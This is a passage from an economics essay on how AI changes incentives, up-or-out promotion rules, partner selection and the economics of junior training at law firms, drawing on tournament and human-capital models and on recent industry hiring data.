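AI may have its largest effect on incentives by weakening the link between a junior's effort and what the partner sees. Suppose an associate checks an AI's report on two hundred contracts. If she reads everything and finds no mistakes, she hands in the same document as a colleague who never looked. The partner can tell them apart only if the report contained a mistake, and perhaps not until the client finds it. In the formula, her effort now changes her output less, so the value of working harder falls in proportion.

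Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, analyses a similar problem in universities. Many prospective economics doctoral students first spend a year or more as a professor's research assistant, on low pay, largely to earn a strong letter of recommendation. An assistant can use AI to produce polished work with little thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering", and the professor cannot easily tell this work apart from that of someone able and diligent. AI also helps more assistants earn strong letters, and since the number of doctoral places is fixed, each letter is worth less. The assistants may end up worse off even though all of them are more productive.

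Professors in Wang's model respond by giving more weight to original contributions and to work they can watch in progress. Partners could do the same, and they have more time to do it because they see an associate for most of a decade. They also decide on promotions themselves instead of relying on someone else's letter. The problem should therefore be milder in a law firm, although Wang offers no data on how severe it is even in universities.

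The nearest model to a promotion tournament with AI comes from Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*. Contestants compete for ranked prizes, which can include promotions, and each one's expected performance is

*ν*(*a*, *θ*) + *ξ*(*b*; *γ*)

where *a* is creative effort, *θ* is the contestant's expertise, *b* is routine effort and *γ* is the power of AI. Creative effort (*ν*) achieves more in expert hands. Routine effort (*ξ*) achieves the same for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. While AI is weak, everyone does some creative work and abler people perform better. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on routine effort, performance is the same at every level of ability, and the ranking carries no information. In between, the less able bunch together while the ablest still stand out.

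Qiu and colleagues recommend harder tasks and a larger share of the rewards for the top performers, because more unequal prizes bring out more creative effort. For a law firm, this would mean keeping partnership scarce and lucrative, which is difficult if AI is also reducing partners' profits. Qiu and colleagues tested their model on nearly 1,500 programs from data-science competitions and found that more able contestants did more creative work but no more routine work. All the competitions predate ChatGPT, so the results support only the part of the theory about weak AI. The model also assumes that AI does not help with creative work, which is less plausible in 2026 than it was a few years ago.

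AI could lead the ablest juniors to work harder or to work less. In the signalling model of Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Less able workers do so, which raises the standard that the ablest must beat to stand out. Those at the top then work harder than they did before AI, while those who buy AI output work less. As the price of AI approaches zero, however, effort collapses for everyone. An associate's AI tools already cost her firm very little, but Cetemen and Ozdenoren note that AI with poor output is still expensive for the amount of good work it yields. Models complete few whole tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark, so juniors cannot yet earn a good reputation by submitting cheap AI output. In the model, everyone also invests too little in skill if AI is abundant and workers can sell their output on the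 side, but few law firms would allow associates to sell work this way.

Juniors usually work in teams, where effort is even harder to see. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) shows that access to AI can lead team members to make no effort, even when the AI is almost useless.

Most evidence on how much AI has weakened signals comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that before language models, people on one freelance platform who spent longer on a job proposal wrote proposals better suited to the job. Cetemen and Ozdenoren report that employers there have since become much less willing to pay for tailored proposals. They also cite a study in which, after an AI writing tool arrived, the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a reply fell by half, and employers paid more attention to work histories. But *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026)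 cites research in which applicants' use of AI sometimes made screening more accurate. A partner also knows far more about an associate than an employer knows about an applicant.

Ranking associates against each other helps a partner judge their effort when a new technology improves everyone's work. If every associate's memos improve because the firm bought a better AI tool, a partner who judges them against a fixed standard will think that all of them are working harder. Comparing associates with each other avoids this mistake because the shared improvement cancels out. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that tournaments beat individual contracts only when such shared shocks are large enough, and rapid progress in AI could be one. But if some associates used better tools, or used them more skilfully, the ranking would reflect that as well.

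AI may also narrow the differences between juniors, as it seemed to do when students revised drafts in the Minnesota trial. Everyone has more reason to try when the race is close than when one person is clearly ahead. This partly offsets the loss from hidden effort, as long as the partner can still see enough of each person's own work to rank them.

Firms could also use software to observe effort more directly, by recording which contracts an associate opened, how long she spent on them and what she changed in the AI's draft. A partner could judge her effort much better from these records than from the finished report alone. Associates could learn to game the records by leaving documents open, and many would dislike being watched. But where the records were reliable, Lazear and Rosen's argument would support paying juniors for their effort as they go, and the firm would have less need to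 motivate them with a distant chance of partnership.

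## Up-or-out rules and the selection of partners

Even a firm that paid associates directly for their effort would have to choose its partners and decide what to do with everyone else. Under Cravath's rule, everyone else had to leave. This looks wasteful, because an associate passed over after eight years knows the clients and earns the firm a profit, while the graduate who replaces her does neither. Swaine defended the rule by arguing that such associates lose heart and block the juniors behind them. Economists have offered four stronger reasons for it, and AI affects each differently. All four theories predate modern AI, so the effects described below are inferences.

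### Keeping the firm honest

Kahn and Huberman (1988), in *Two-sided Uncertainty and "Up-or-Out" Contracts*, consider a worker deciding whether to learn things useful mainly at her own firm, such as how its biggest client likes to negotiate. The firm can promise to pay her more if she becomes more valuable to it. But the firm also judges her value, and it saves money by underrating her.

Suppose a firm promises $700,000 a year to any associate who proves to be worth at least that much, and associates it passes over can earn $400,000 elsewhere. One associate is worth $900,000. If the firm can keep people without promoting them, it can claim that she fell short, pay her $450,000 and make $450,000 a year from her instead of $200,000. Associates who expect this will not bother to learn. If the firm has to dismiss anyone it does not promote, lying about her costs it $200,000 a year, so it promotes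 her. But an associate worth $600,000 then has to leave, even though she and the firm would both gain if she stayed for $500,000.

In *Up or Over?*, Gordanier (2003) doubts that law firms need a remedy as drastic as up-or-out. Recruits can look up how many associates a firm has promoted, so a firm that cheats associates out of promotion will find it harder to recruit. This will matter to younger partners, though perhaps not to those close to retirement.

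A firm is tempted to underrate an associate when it profits from keeping her in her old job. If AI does most of that job, the profit shrinks and the firm no longer needs an up-or-out rule to make it assess her honestly. Associates who miss promotion may leave anyway, because the firm has little work for them. If AI instead makes experienced associates more profitable, the firm has more to gain from underrating them, and the rule becomes more useful.

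### Telling rivals who is good

Waldman (1990) extends the argument to skills that are useful at any firm. Rival employers cannot see most of an associate's work, so her skill alone may not bring her better offers, and her own firm can underpay her. Under an up-or-out rule, the firm's decision to keep her shows rivals that it thinks she is good. They will bid for her, so her firm has to pay her more, which gives juniors a reason to build general skills.

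AI could make a firm's partnership decisions a more valuable signal to rival firms. If AI polishes everyone's writing, a rival learns little from an applicant's drafts and has to rely more on her employer's opinion. But her employer may also find it harder to judge her, in which case rivals learn less from its decision. Firms have already weakened the signal by giving the title of partner to many people who do not share the profits.

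### Making room for the next candidate

O'Flaherty and Siow (1995), in *Up-or-Out Rules in the Market for Lawyers*, treat a junior post as a test. A senior lawyer works with a junior one and gradually learns whether he would make a good partner. Once she knows he would not, keeping him takes up a place she could use to test someone else. The firm may therefore dismiss him even if he brings in more money than he costs.

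O'Flaherty and Siow used data on large New York firms and found that a new associate is unlikely to be suitable for partnership, that work as an associate is not an especially good guide to who is suitable, and that promoting the wrong person is expensive. Firms therefore grow slowly, and growth accounts for only 5% to 7% of the present value of their profits.

AI seems more likely to strengthen this reason than the other three, because a firm with fewer junior posts can test fewer people at a time. Suppose the firm from the previous section, which cuts its associates from 200 to 120, tests each candidate for eight years. It can start 15 new candidates a year instead of 25, or only about 11 if people it has already passed over hold 30 of the 120 posts.

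This assumes that everyone who stays takes a place that could be used to test a new associate. Gordanier objects that permanent associates need little supervision and help to train new ones, so they may free partners' time. He also points out that the number of associates per equity partner ranged from 1.23 to 4.34 among 24 of New York's most profitable firms, which is hard to explain if each junior needs a fixed amount of a partner's time. An experienced associate who checks AI's work would free even more of partners' time.

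### Stopping associates from leaving with clients

A law firm's most valuable asset is its relationships with clients, which it cannot own. American ethics rules let clients change lawyers whenever they like and bar firms from making lawyers sign non-compete agreements. Lawyers can therefore leave and take clients with them, which Rebitzer and Taylor (2006) call "grabbing and leaving". In *When Knowledge is an Asset*, they argue that up-or-out rules limit this danger. Paul Cravath knew the danger first-hand because he had taken the Westinghouse business with him when he left an earlier firm.

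In one model of law firms, only senior lawyers can take a client with them when they leave. A partnership is stable only if each partner brings in at least as much as she takes out, because otherwise the others would gain by taking the client and leaving her behind. The partners therefore maximise profit per partner rather than total profit, and keep their number small. They fill the remaining posts with associates, most of whom must leave before they know the clients well enough to take them.

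Rebitzer and Taylor give an example in which an experienced lawyer does the work of two beginners. A company that owned its client relationships would employ 16 beginners and 16 experienced lawyers and dismiss nobody. A partnership would have six partners and 15 associates, and would promote 40% of the associates. If the work became slightly more valuable, the partnership would have four partners and 20 associates, and would promote 20%. Higher profits make each partner's share larger than what the last partner brings in, so the firm can support fewer partners.

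Now suppose AI takes over the work of nine associates. The table shows Rebitzer and Taylor's conditions for this case, with the cost of AI given relative to what lawyers could earn elsewhere.

| | Partners | Associates | Share promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| AI costs as much as nine lawyers | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| AI costs as much as eight lawyers and the firm keeps the saving | 4 | 10 | 40% |
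| AI costs as much as seven and a half lawyers and the firm keeps the saving | 3 | 12 | 25% |

If AI saves nothing, or if clients get the whole saving through lower fees, the firm hires only the associates it needs to replace its partners and promotes all of them. An AI system cannot leave and take a client with it, so the firm can use AI to fill the posts it used to give to associates it expected to dismiss. If the partners keep the saving, their profits rise, they protect their shares by admitting fewer new partners, and dismissals continue. Small changes have large effects in this example, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

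Client contact also affects how long a firm can keep an associate. Rebitzer and Taylor reason that a firm could employ associates indefinitely if those associates never met its clients. A lawyer who spends her days checking AI's contract reviews is unlikely to take a client with her if she leaves, so the firm can safely keep her. If she instead spends the time AI saves in meetings with clients, she could be in a position to take them sooner, and the firm may have to decide earlier whether to make her a partner.

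This argument applies less to accounting firms, because accountants regularly sign non-compete agreements. American courts can enforce these agreements if their duration and geographic area are reasonable.

### When it pays to keep people who miss partnership

Dismissing an associate wastes any knowledge she has that is useful only at her firm. When associates have a lot of this knowledge, the firm does better with ordinary promotion, in which it promotes some people and keeps the rest in their current jobs. Ordinary promotion works badly when partners and associates do similar work. Promoting an associate then adds little to her output, but the firm has to pay her more because the promotion reveals her ability to rival firms. The firm therefore promotes too few people, and juniors have little prospect of moving up. An up-or-out rule corrects this by making the firm either promote a good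 associate or lose her.

On this reasoning, firms should use up-or-out where skills are general, whereas Kahn and Huberman's theory suggests they should use it to encourage workers to learn skills specific to the firm. Some evidence favours the first view. Gorman (1999) compared law firms in a national directory from 1996–97 and found up-or-out less common where the work was more complex, and where lawyers therefore probably relied more on knowledge of their own firm. She also found it less common where client relationships mattered less, as Rebitzer and Taylor's theory would predict.

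AI could favour either up-or-out rules or keeping associates who are not promoted. Associates who no longer do routine work may spend their time on problems much like a partner's, which favours up-or-out. They may also learn to use AI tools that many firms buy from the same suppliers, and this would favour up-or-out too because the skill is useful at other firms. But if their remaining work depends mostly on knowing the firm's own clients, colleagues and past work, the firm has more reason to keep them.

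Gordanier argues that firms offer permanent associate positions as a consolation prize, to motivate people who would otherwise see no point in trying. But the firm must then make partnership more lucrative so that its ablest associates don't settle for the lesser position. He concludes that firms will keep people who miss partnership when those people are worth much more to the firm than they could earn elsewhere. AI would therefore encourage firms to keep them if it raises what they produce by more than it raises their outside offers.

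### The growth of non-equity partners and counsel

Law firms now keep many of the people they would once have dismissed. In 2025, non-equity partners made up more than half of partners in the Am Law 200 for the first time, at 50.9%, according to SurePoint. Those firms promoted a record 3,732 lawyers to partner that year, 50% more than in 2024, and SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) attributes the number of promotions to the rapid growth of non-equity tiers.

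Some lawyers pass through the non-equity tier on the way to equity, and others stay in it. PwC's *2025 BRASS Initial Release* (2025) reports that 81.9% of partners with less than 11 years of experience at Am Law 100 firms were non-equity partners in 2024. The share was 61.8% among those with 11 to 15 years, 40.7% at 16 to 20 and 30.3% at 21 to 25. These figures compare different people at a single point in time, and the most experienced group made partner when the tier was smaller. A larger share of today's new partners may therefore never reach equity.

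Firms are also hiring more counsel, experienced lawyers outside the partnership. SurePoint reports that hires of counsel from other firms reached a record in 2025 and grew faster than hires of associates (up 11.7%) or partners (up 10.6%). It explains that counsel "don't dilute equity", meaning they add experience without taking a share of the profits. In NALP's survey, *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026), counsel and staff attorneys made up 19.5% of lawyers hired from elsewhere.

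AI did not start the move away from strict up-or-out rules. Gordanier was already trying to explain it in 2003, when most of the firms that had dropped these rules were outside the top Wall Street group. The newest figures do not separate the effect of AI from that of the wish to protect partners' profits. Mayer Brown reports that 82% of firm leaders surveyed by Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting in late 2025 planned to increase their number of equity partners within two years, up from 73% a year earlier. Despite the earlier plans, the number of equity partners had fallen slightly by that autumn.

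### Choosing the best of a smaller class

A firm that hires fewer associates has fewer people to choose its partners from. Suppose that ability as a partner follows a bell curve and that the firm wants the single best person in a class. If it could observe ability perfectly, the best of 100 entrants would on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 would be 2.25. Halving the class lowers the average by only 0.26 standard deviations, because the 50 people the firm did not hire had only an even chance of including the best of the 100.

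In reality the firm sees an associate's work, which reflects her ability imperfectly. The expected ability of the person it chooses is then

*r* × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected ability of the best of *n* entrants and *r* is the correlation between observed work and ability. A correlation of one means that the work reveals ability exactly, and zero means that it reveals nothing.

| Entrants | Ability seen perfectly | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 |
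|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 1.12 |

If AI-assisted work lowers the correlation between associates' observed performance and their ability from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected ability of the partner chosen from a class of 100 falls by 0.50 standard deviations. Halving the class at the original correlation lowers it by only 0.18. A firm with a correlation of 0.7 can do as well with 17 entrants as a firm with a correlation of 0.5 does with 100. Even a fall in the correlation from 0.7 to 0.63 lowers expected ability as much as halving the class.

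These correlations are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them in law firms. The formula also assumes that ability and observed work have a joint normal distribution, that the smaller class is as good on average as the larger one, and that the firm promotes whoever's work looks best. If a firm cuts its class by rejecting the applicants it rates lowest, it loses less than the table shows. Promoting several people narrows the difference between the loss from a smaller class and the loss from weaker information. If a large class shrinks by half, so that the firm promotes the top 10% instead of the top 5%, the firm loses 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 from weaker information.

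Departures also make class size matter more. Firms lost 19% of their associates in 2025, and 83% of those who left did so within five years of joining, according to the NALP Foundation (2026), which studies legal careers. If 19% of a class left every year, about 19 of 100 entrants would remain after eight years, or about nine of 50. If those who left were as able as those who stayed, halving the class would lower the average ability of new partners by 0.25 standard deviations, and the weaker information would lower it by 0.37. The most able associates may be the most likely to get other offers, so the actual declines could be larger.

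Whether AI makes ability harder to see depends on what associates do instead of routine work. Reviewing contracts was never a good test of whether someone could advise a board, and O'Flaherty and Siow found that associates' work was a poor guide to how good they would be as partners, even before AI. If associates spend more time advising clients and defending their reasoning in front of partners, the correlation between their performance and their ability as partners could rise. With a correlation of 0.8, a class of 50 associates would produce a slightly better partner than a class of 100 with a correlation of 0.7.

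A firm can also collect more evidence before it decides. If the errors in different pieces of work are independent, a partner learns as much from about three pieces that each have a correlation of 0.5 with ability as from one with a correlation of 0.7. This favours a longer trial, such as the non-equity tier, where the firm can watch someone bring in clients and run matters for several years before giving her a share of the profits. But AI polish could hide the same weakness every time, and then more work samples would not help. Partners would learn more by asking an associate to explain, without AI, why she chose one argument over another.

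### Letting rivals do the testing

A firm can hire associates whom other firms have already tested and trained, instead of testing a large entry-level class itself. The NALP Foundation found that 141 firms in the United States and Canada hired 3,296 lateral associates and 3,039 entry-level ones in 2025. The year before, they had hired more entry-level associates than laterals. SurePoint puts laterals at 51% of associate hires in the Am Law 200. The table shows SurePoint's figures for those firms, with percentages calculated from its counts.

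| Year | Lateral associates hired | Laterals' share of associate hires | New partners who had joined as laterals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,400 | 53% | 65% |
| 2022 | 8,941 | 54% | 66% |
| 2023 | 6,476 | 46% | 67% |
| 2024 | 7,000 | 49% | 70% |
| 2025 | 7,852 | 51% | 71% |

Lateral hiring was higher in 2021 and 2022, before AI could do much legal work, so the recent rise looks more like a recovery than a response to AI. The NALP Foundation likewise describes 2025 as a return to the pattern of earlier years. At midsize firms, laterals' share of associate hires fell from about 67% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 because those firms hired 26% more new graduates. The share of new partners who joined as laterals has risen more steadily. These partners include people who moved early in their careers, so firms had still observed many of them for years before promoting them.

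Firms' plans hint more strongly at change. In Citi and Hildebrandt's survey, 86% of large firms planned to have more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes, SurePoint reports. According to Above the Law, a majority planned to favor experienced associates from other firms over entry-level hires. Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* quotes the survey's explanation that the shift to more senior associates is "likely driven by the adoption of generative AI". A quarter of firms expected their leverage to change by 2027, whereas 91% in the previous survey had expected no change from AI by 2026.

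Firms that do not plan larger classes may keep them the same size. Brad Hildebrandt, who co-wrote the survey report, told Bloomberg Law that he did not expect AI to cause layoffs of associates. The wider job market suggests that experienced people are in demand. Employment in American legal services rose by 1.8% in the year to July 2026, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, while the largest firms hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025. But the employment figure includes paralegals and assistants, so it is only a rough guide to demand for lawyers.

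Associates hired from rivals may be weaker than they look, because an associate's current employer knows her work best and will try hardest to keep her if she is good. Many also leave for better pay, or because a partner they worked for has left, and in those cases the move is little evidence of their ability. SurePoint finds that lateral hires are about as likely as graduates to stay three years at their new firm. Of associates hired between 2015 and 2022, 52% of laterals stayed that long, compared with 49% of graduates from the 14 top-ranked law schools and 54% of graduates from other schools.

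Firms cannot all select this way at once. Suppose ten firms each hire 40 graduates a year, and half of those graduates are still in private practice five years later. That leaves 200 experienced associates, or 20 per firm. If five of the firms stop hiring graduates, only 100 experienced associates will be available five years later, but the ten firms will still want 200. They will probably bid up pay, which also draws juniors away from the firms that trained them, a problem discussed in *Paying for training with routine work*.

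A fifth-year associate is easier to judge than a graduate because some firm has already given her work and watched how she did it. If every firm waits for another to do this, there will be less evidence about which lawyers are good. Company legal departments, courts and government could provide some of this evidence, though work there may reveal little about whether someone can win clients for a law firm.

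### Whether winning clients will count for more

If AI makes it harder to tell associates apart by their legal work, firms may give more weight to the clients each associate brings in. Fees from clients are easy to measure, and a lawyer cannot win a client's loyalty by using AI to improve a memo. The ability to win business may also become scarcer relative to technical skill. Gordanier assumes in his model that every associate can do research, but only the most able can attract clients once they become partners.

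Interviews about equity candidates that Galanter and Henderson cited in 2008 suggest that firms were giving more weight to clients when choosing partners long before AI. SurePoint now reports that firms increasingly promote lawyers with portable business, meaning clients who would follow them to another firm. Neither account shows that AI has made clients matter more.

Choosing partners for the clients they bring in could also go wrong. An associate's client list depends partly on which partners she worked for and whether they introduced her, so it may reflect her luck as much as her ability. A firm that relies on AI also needs partners who notice when an AI-written contract omits an important protection, and a lawyer who is good at winning work may not notice. Some firms could solve this by having counsel or non-equity partners check the work for the partners who win clients.

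Associates also need to meet clients before they can show that they can win them. In Rebitzer and Taylor's theory, partners have a reason to prevent this, because an associate who knows a client well can leave and take the client along. A firm that wants to choose partners for their ability to win clients therefore has to let associates build those relationships and accept that some will leave with clients, or wait until people reach the non-equity tier to find out who is good at winning business.

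## Paying for training with routine work

A firm that hires a rival's fifth-year associate benefits from five years of training that the rival provided. This should discourage firms from training anyone, but the economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s that they often do it anyway because trainees cover the cost by accepting lower wages. That arrangement depends on trainees doing valuable work while they learn, and AI could take over that work.

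### Becker's training problem

Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, separates specific training, which is useful only at the firm that provides it, from general training, which is useful at many firms. Once a worker has general skills, rivals will pay him what they are worth. His own firm has to match them, so it earns nothing on the training. Becker concluded that firms will provide general training only if the trainee bears the cost, which he does by accepting a lower wage:

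*W* = *P* − *C*

In a simple model, a trainee's wage is the value of what he could produce if he spent no time learning, minus the full cost of training him, including the hours he spends on it. Suppose a graduate could produce $200,000 of work a year and his training costs $150,000, so he earns $50,000. If AI halves the market value of his work and his training still costs $150,000, his wage falls to minus $50,000, which means he would have to pay the firm to take him.

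Few graduates have that kind of money, and lenders are wary because they cannot repossess a skill. As Garicano told Epoch AI in an interview, nobody can pledge themselves as collateral. An apprenticeship avoids this problem because the trainee does routine work in exchange for training. This does not require a low salary. In the earlier example of a partner with three associates, each associate brought in $972,000 and cost $450,000, and the difference covered the partner's teaching and left her a profit.

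Becker assumed perfectly competitive labour markets, but real ones have frictions. Acemoglu and Pischke show that firms may pay for general training when frictions hold down skilled workers' pay relative to what they produce, because the firm then keeps part of the return. Barron, Berger and Black (1999), in *Replacing General Training with Specific Training*, summarise evidence that workers mostly do not pay for training through lower starting wages. Both findings suggest that firms would still provide some training if routine work disappeared. This is less certain for large law firms, because rivals bid openly for their associates and the training takes years.

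### Why seniors teach slowly

Becker's trainee could also leave halfway through, before his work has covered the cost of teaching him. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, ask what a senior would do if no contract could bind the trainee to stay. In their model, the trainee starts with no money and no knowledge, and the senior could teach him everything at once at no cost to herself. If she did, he would leave immediately and she would get nothing. So she teaches him gradually, and he keeps working for her in order to learn the rest.

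The pace follows from what he could earn by leaving. Measure output as a share of what a fully trained person produces in a year, and let *r* be the annual rate at which both of them discount the future. A trainee who leaves with enough knowledge to produce *y* a year has prospects worth *y*/*r*. If he stays, he earns nothing until training ends at time *T* and then produces one unit a year for himself, which at time *t* is worth *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))/*r*. The senior teaches him just enough that the two are equal:

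*y*(*t*) = *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The value of his knowledge therefore grows at the rate *r*. If he starts at a share *x* of full output, he reaches the top after

*T* = ln(1/*x*)/*r*

Each year's output is larger than the last by the same percentage that discounting takes away, so every year of training is worth *x* to the senior at the outset. Her total gain is *x* multiplied by *T*:

gain = *x* ln(1/*x*)/*r*

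A higher starting share gives her a more productive trainee for a shorter time. Her gain is greatest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 37%, where *e* is Euler's number. Training then lasts 1/*r* years, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10%. In that case, she gives away the first 37% at the start and earns the equivalent of 3.7 years of a trained person's output. An earlier version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo (2013), derives the same result using separate periods instead of continuous time.

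All of this delay is artificial, since in the model she could have taught him on the first day. The delay also gets longer as people become more patient. At a discount rate of 5%, training takes twenty years.

The evidence that professional firms behave this way is anecdotal. In the 2013 version, Garicano and Rayo point to consulting firms that keep juniors as generalists although most partners are specialists, and to law associates who spend years on drudgery while "paying their dues". Cravath also made associates rotate before they specialised, though he regarded this as good teaching. In practice, learning takes time, so some of those years are necessary, and associates earn salaries while they train. The model is more useful for explaining why both sides keep to the bargain than for predicting how long it lasts.

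### What happens when AI does the beginner's work

A trainee who knows less than AI has no work to offer as payment for training, so the senior must first bring the trainee above AI's level. AI therefore sets a minimum for *x*. In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), the outcome depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is a fully trained person's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

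If the ratio is above *e*, AI's level is below 37% of full output. The senior would have given away that much knowledge anyway, so training lasts as long as before and is at least as profitable. If the ratio is below *e*, she has to give away more than she would like, which leaves her less to exchange for work. The table applies the formulas above with a 10% discount rate, assuming that AI has not changed what a trained person produces.

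| Novice's output when he just beats AI, as a share of full output | Expertise leverage ratio | Years of training | Senior's gain, in years of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.7 or more | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

When AI has 60% of full knowledge, training takes about half as long, but the senior loses only 17% of her gain because the trainee is more productive from the start. Her gain then shrinks quickly as AI approaches full knowledge.

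Whether a firm stops training depends on what else a trainee costs. If recruiting and settling in a trainee costs the equivalent of two years of full output, training stops paying once AI reaches about 77%. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) likewise warns that collapse is most likely where these initial costs are high. *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (Slaw, 2026) reports that one law firm's student recruitment took nearly $500,000 a year in lawyers' time and expenses before the students had billed an hour.

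Until that point, shorter training is good for trainees. At 60%, a trainee starts working for himself after five years instead of ten, and his prospects on the first day are worth 6.0 years of full output instead of 3.7. He gains more than the senior loses, because AI has removed some of the artificial delay. He is worse off if the senior decides not to take him on at all.

These calculations count everything the trainee produces once he is better than AI. But clients who can get AI's output almost for free may pay people only for what they add to it. If so, training would still last ten years, but with AI at 60% the senior's gain would fall by 60%, to about 1.5 years of full output. AI would then threaten training more than the table shows.

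The theory also assumes that AI takes over the easiest work first. An interviewer for Epoch AI objected that AI is often good at tasks people find hard and bad at tasks they find easy. Garicano replied that the assumption holds in fields such as law and consulting, where people need to know more than the AI to correct its mistakes. Juniors may still be able to do other useful work. Slaw describes how Jacob Murad, a former corporate lawyer who runs a firm of 150 people, has moved his juniors from first drafts and research memos to client intake calls and presentations. If clients will pay for that work, it can fund the juniors' training.

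### When AI makes experts more valuable

AI can also raise the top of the ratio by making trained lawyers more productive. Trainees will work longer to become more productive lawyers, so a fairly small improvement can make training as profitable for the senior as it was before. Suppose AI matches 60% of what a trained person used to produce. A trained person's output would have to rise by 63% to bring the ratio back up to *e*, but a rise of only 11% returns the senior's gain to its old level, with training lasting about six years. If AI matches 80% of the old output, the senior's gain recovers after a 27% rise. Training is therefore as profitable as before whenever the ratio is above *e*, and it may be even when the ratio is below *e*.

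Nobody has measured the ratio in any profession. Garicano told Epoch AI that the paper was pure theory and invited others to estimate it, and he agreed with the interviewer that any estimate could soon be out of date. The ratio probably varies widely between practices. In what Maister called pharmacy work, an expert may not produce much more than a competent beginner, so the ratio is low and the bargain is likely to fail early. In what he called brain surgery, the expert's advantage is large. But pharmacy practices employ the most juniors, so the bargain may be weakest in the practices where most people train.

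### Why loans might not be enough

In Garicano and Rayo's account, training breaks down because the trainee cannot pay in cash, a problem that loans might solve. But Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia argue in *Immiserizing Automation* (2026) that automating junior work can leave an economy poorer even if everyone can borrow freely and no market fails.

In one model, people choose between a job that needs no experience and a career in which they must work as juniors before they can become seniors. Firms will not pay a junior more than it costs to automate his work, so cheaper automation lowers junior pay. Cheaper automation also makes seniors more productive, so firms compete for them and their pay rises. When automation is only slightly cheaper than people, it saves almost nothing, and senior pay rises by exactly as much as junior pay falls.

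People value pay less the later they receive it. Suppose junior pay falls by $20,000 a year and senior pay, twenty years later, rises by $20,000 a year. To a graduate who discounts the future at 5% a year, the later $20,000 is worth about $7,500 today. The career pays the same in total but is less attractive, so fewer people enter it and the economy eventually has fewer experienced workers.

This lowers output because people who leave the career with a ladder produce less over their working lives. Someone undecided between the two paths sees the same present value in both. The career with a ladder pays later, so its total pay before discounting must be higher, and that total reflects what the person produces over a working life. Asriyan and colleagues prove that automating junior tasks always reduces long-run output when the cost savings are small enough, and always raises it when they are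 large enough. Automating senior tasks has the opposite effect, since it moves pay earlier.

Output rises at first and declines later. It rises because the economy still has all the seniors who trained under the old system. Those seniors gain most, because they earned the old junior wage and now earn the new senior wage. For the same reason, any policy that prevented the later decline would make somebody worse off. Enforceable long-term wage contracts would not prevent it. Limits on borrowing could make the decline larger or smaller, because they discourage people from entering the career but also lower interest rates for those who do.

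Asriyan and colleagues use industrial robots in the United States as evidence. They estimate that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. With cost savings of 30%, their model implies that robots raised output, including work done at home, by 2.6%, compared with 3.5% if nobody had turned away from careers that need experience. In the model, 4.5% of men aged 20 to 59 left the labour force as a result. The actual share of these men outside the labour force rose by 4.6 percentage points between 1980 and 2019. Other causes surely contributed to that rise, so the model probably overstates the effect.

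They also compared industries in census data from 1970 onwards. Among industries equally exposed to robots overall, those where the exposure fell more heavily on younger workers lost about 10% more jobs for each standard deviation of difference. Their workforces also aged, and pay rose more steeply over a career. All three results fit the theory, but industries whose young workers do the most automatable jobs may have declined for other reasons, such as competition from imports.

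It is uncertain whether this theory applies to law, for two reasons. First, it predicts a loss only when savings are small. AI costs very little per legal task, but the time lawyers spend checking its work could make the true saving modest. Second, the mechanism depends on lower junior pay putting people off, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, and law school enrolment has risen. For now, firms' reluctance to hire seems to be a bigger obstacle than graduates' reluctance to apply.

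### Ways to restore the bargain

Becker's own solution is lower starting pay, but the cut would have to be large. In the example of the partner with three associates, losing 40% of an associate's hours cut her profit on him from $522,000 to $133,000. To restore it through his pay, she would have to reduce his total cost from $450,000 to about $61,000. She may settle for less profit, but she also has to compete for recruits. Slaw reports that firms still secure top law students two and a half years before they start, sometimes with five-figure payments. A firm that cut pay when others did not would lose its best candidates. If all firms cut it, they would shift pay further towards the end of a career, the problem Asriyan and colleagues describe.

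Under a **training bond**, a trainee promises to stay for some years after training, or to repay the cost if he leaves. Rayo suggested to Kellogg Insight a version in which people accept lower pay for an extended period once they are trained. This lets trainees pay when they can afford to, but the firm has to enforce the agreement. Garicano told Epoch AI that someone who owes a share of future earnings has less reason to work hard. He described professional football, where a club receives a fee when a player it trained moves on, as an unusual exception. At American law firms, a large repayment clause could meet the same objection as a non-compete agreement, because it stops lawyers from leaving.

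A firm needs no bond to keep the part of a lawyer's output that depends on its own name and clients. Garicano and Rayo extend their model so that the firm keeps that part every year after training ends. If that part is 20% of output, AI at the 60% level reduces the firm's gain from training by 5%, compared with 17% when all skills are portable. This favours firms with strong brands over those whose partners can take clients with them when they leave.

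**Client-funded training.** Clients have always paid for some training through the hours juniors bill, and they could pay for it openly, for example through a fee for an associate to attend their meetings. There seems to be no published evidence on how well this works. A client faces the same problem as Becker's firm, since the associate may leave and use the training to serve somebody else. Paying openly makes most sense for large clients who expect to work with the same lawyers for years or to hire them later.

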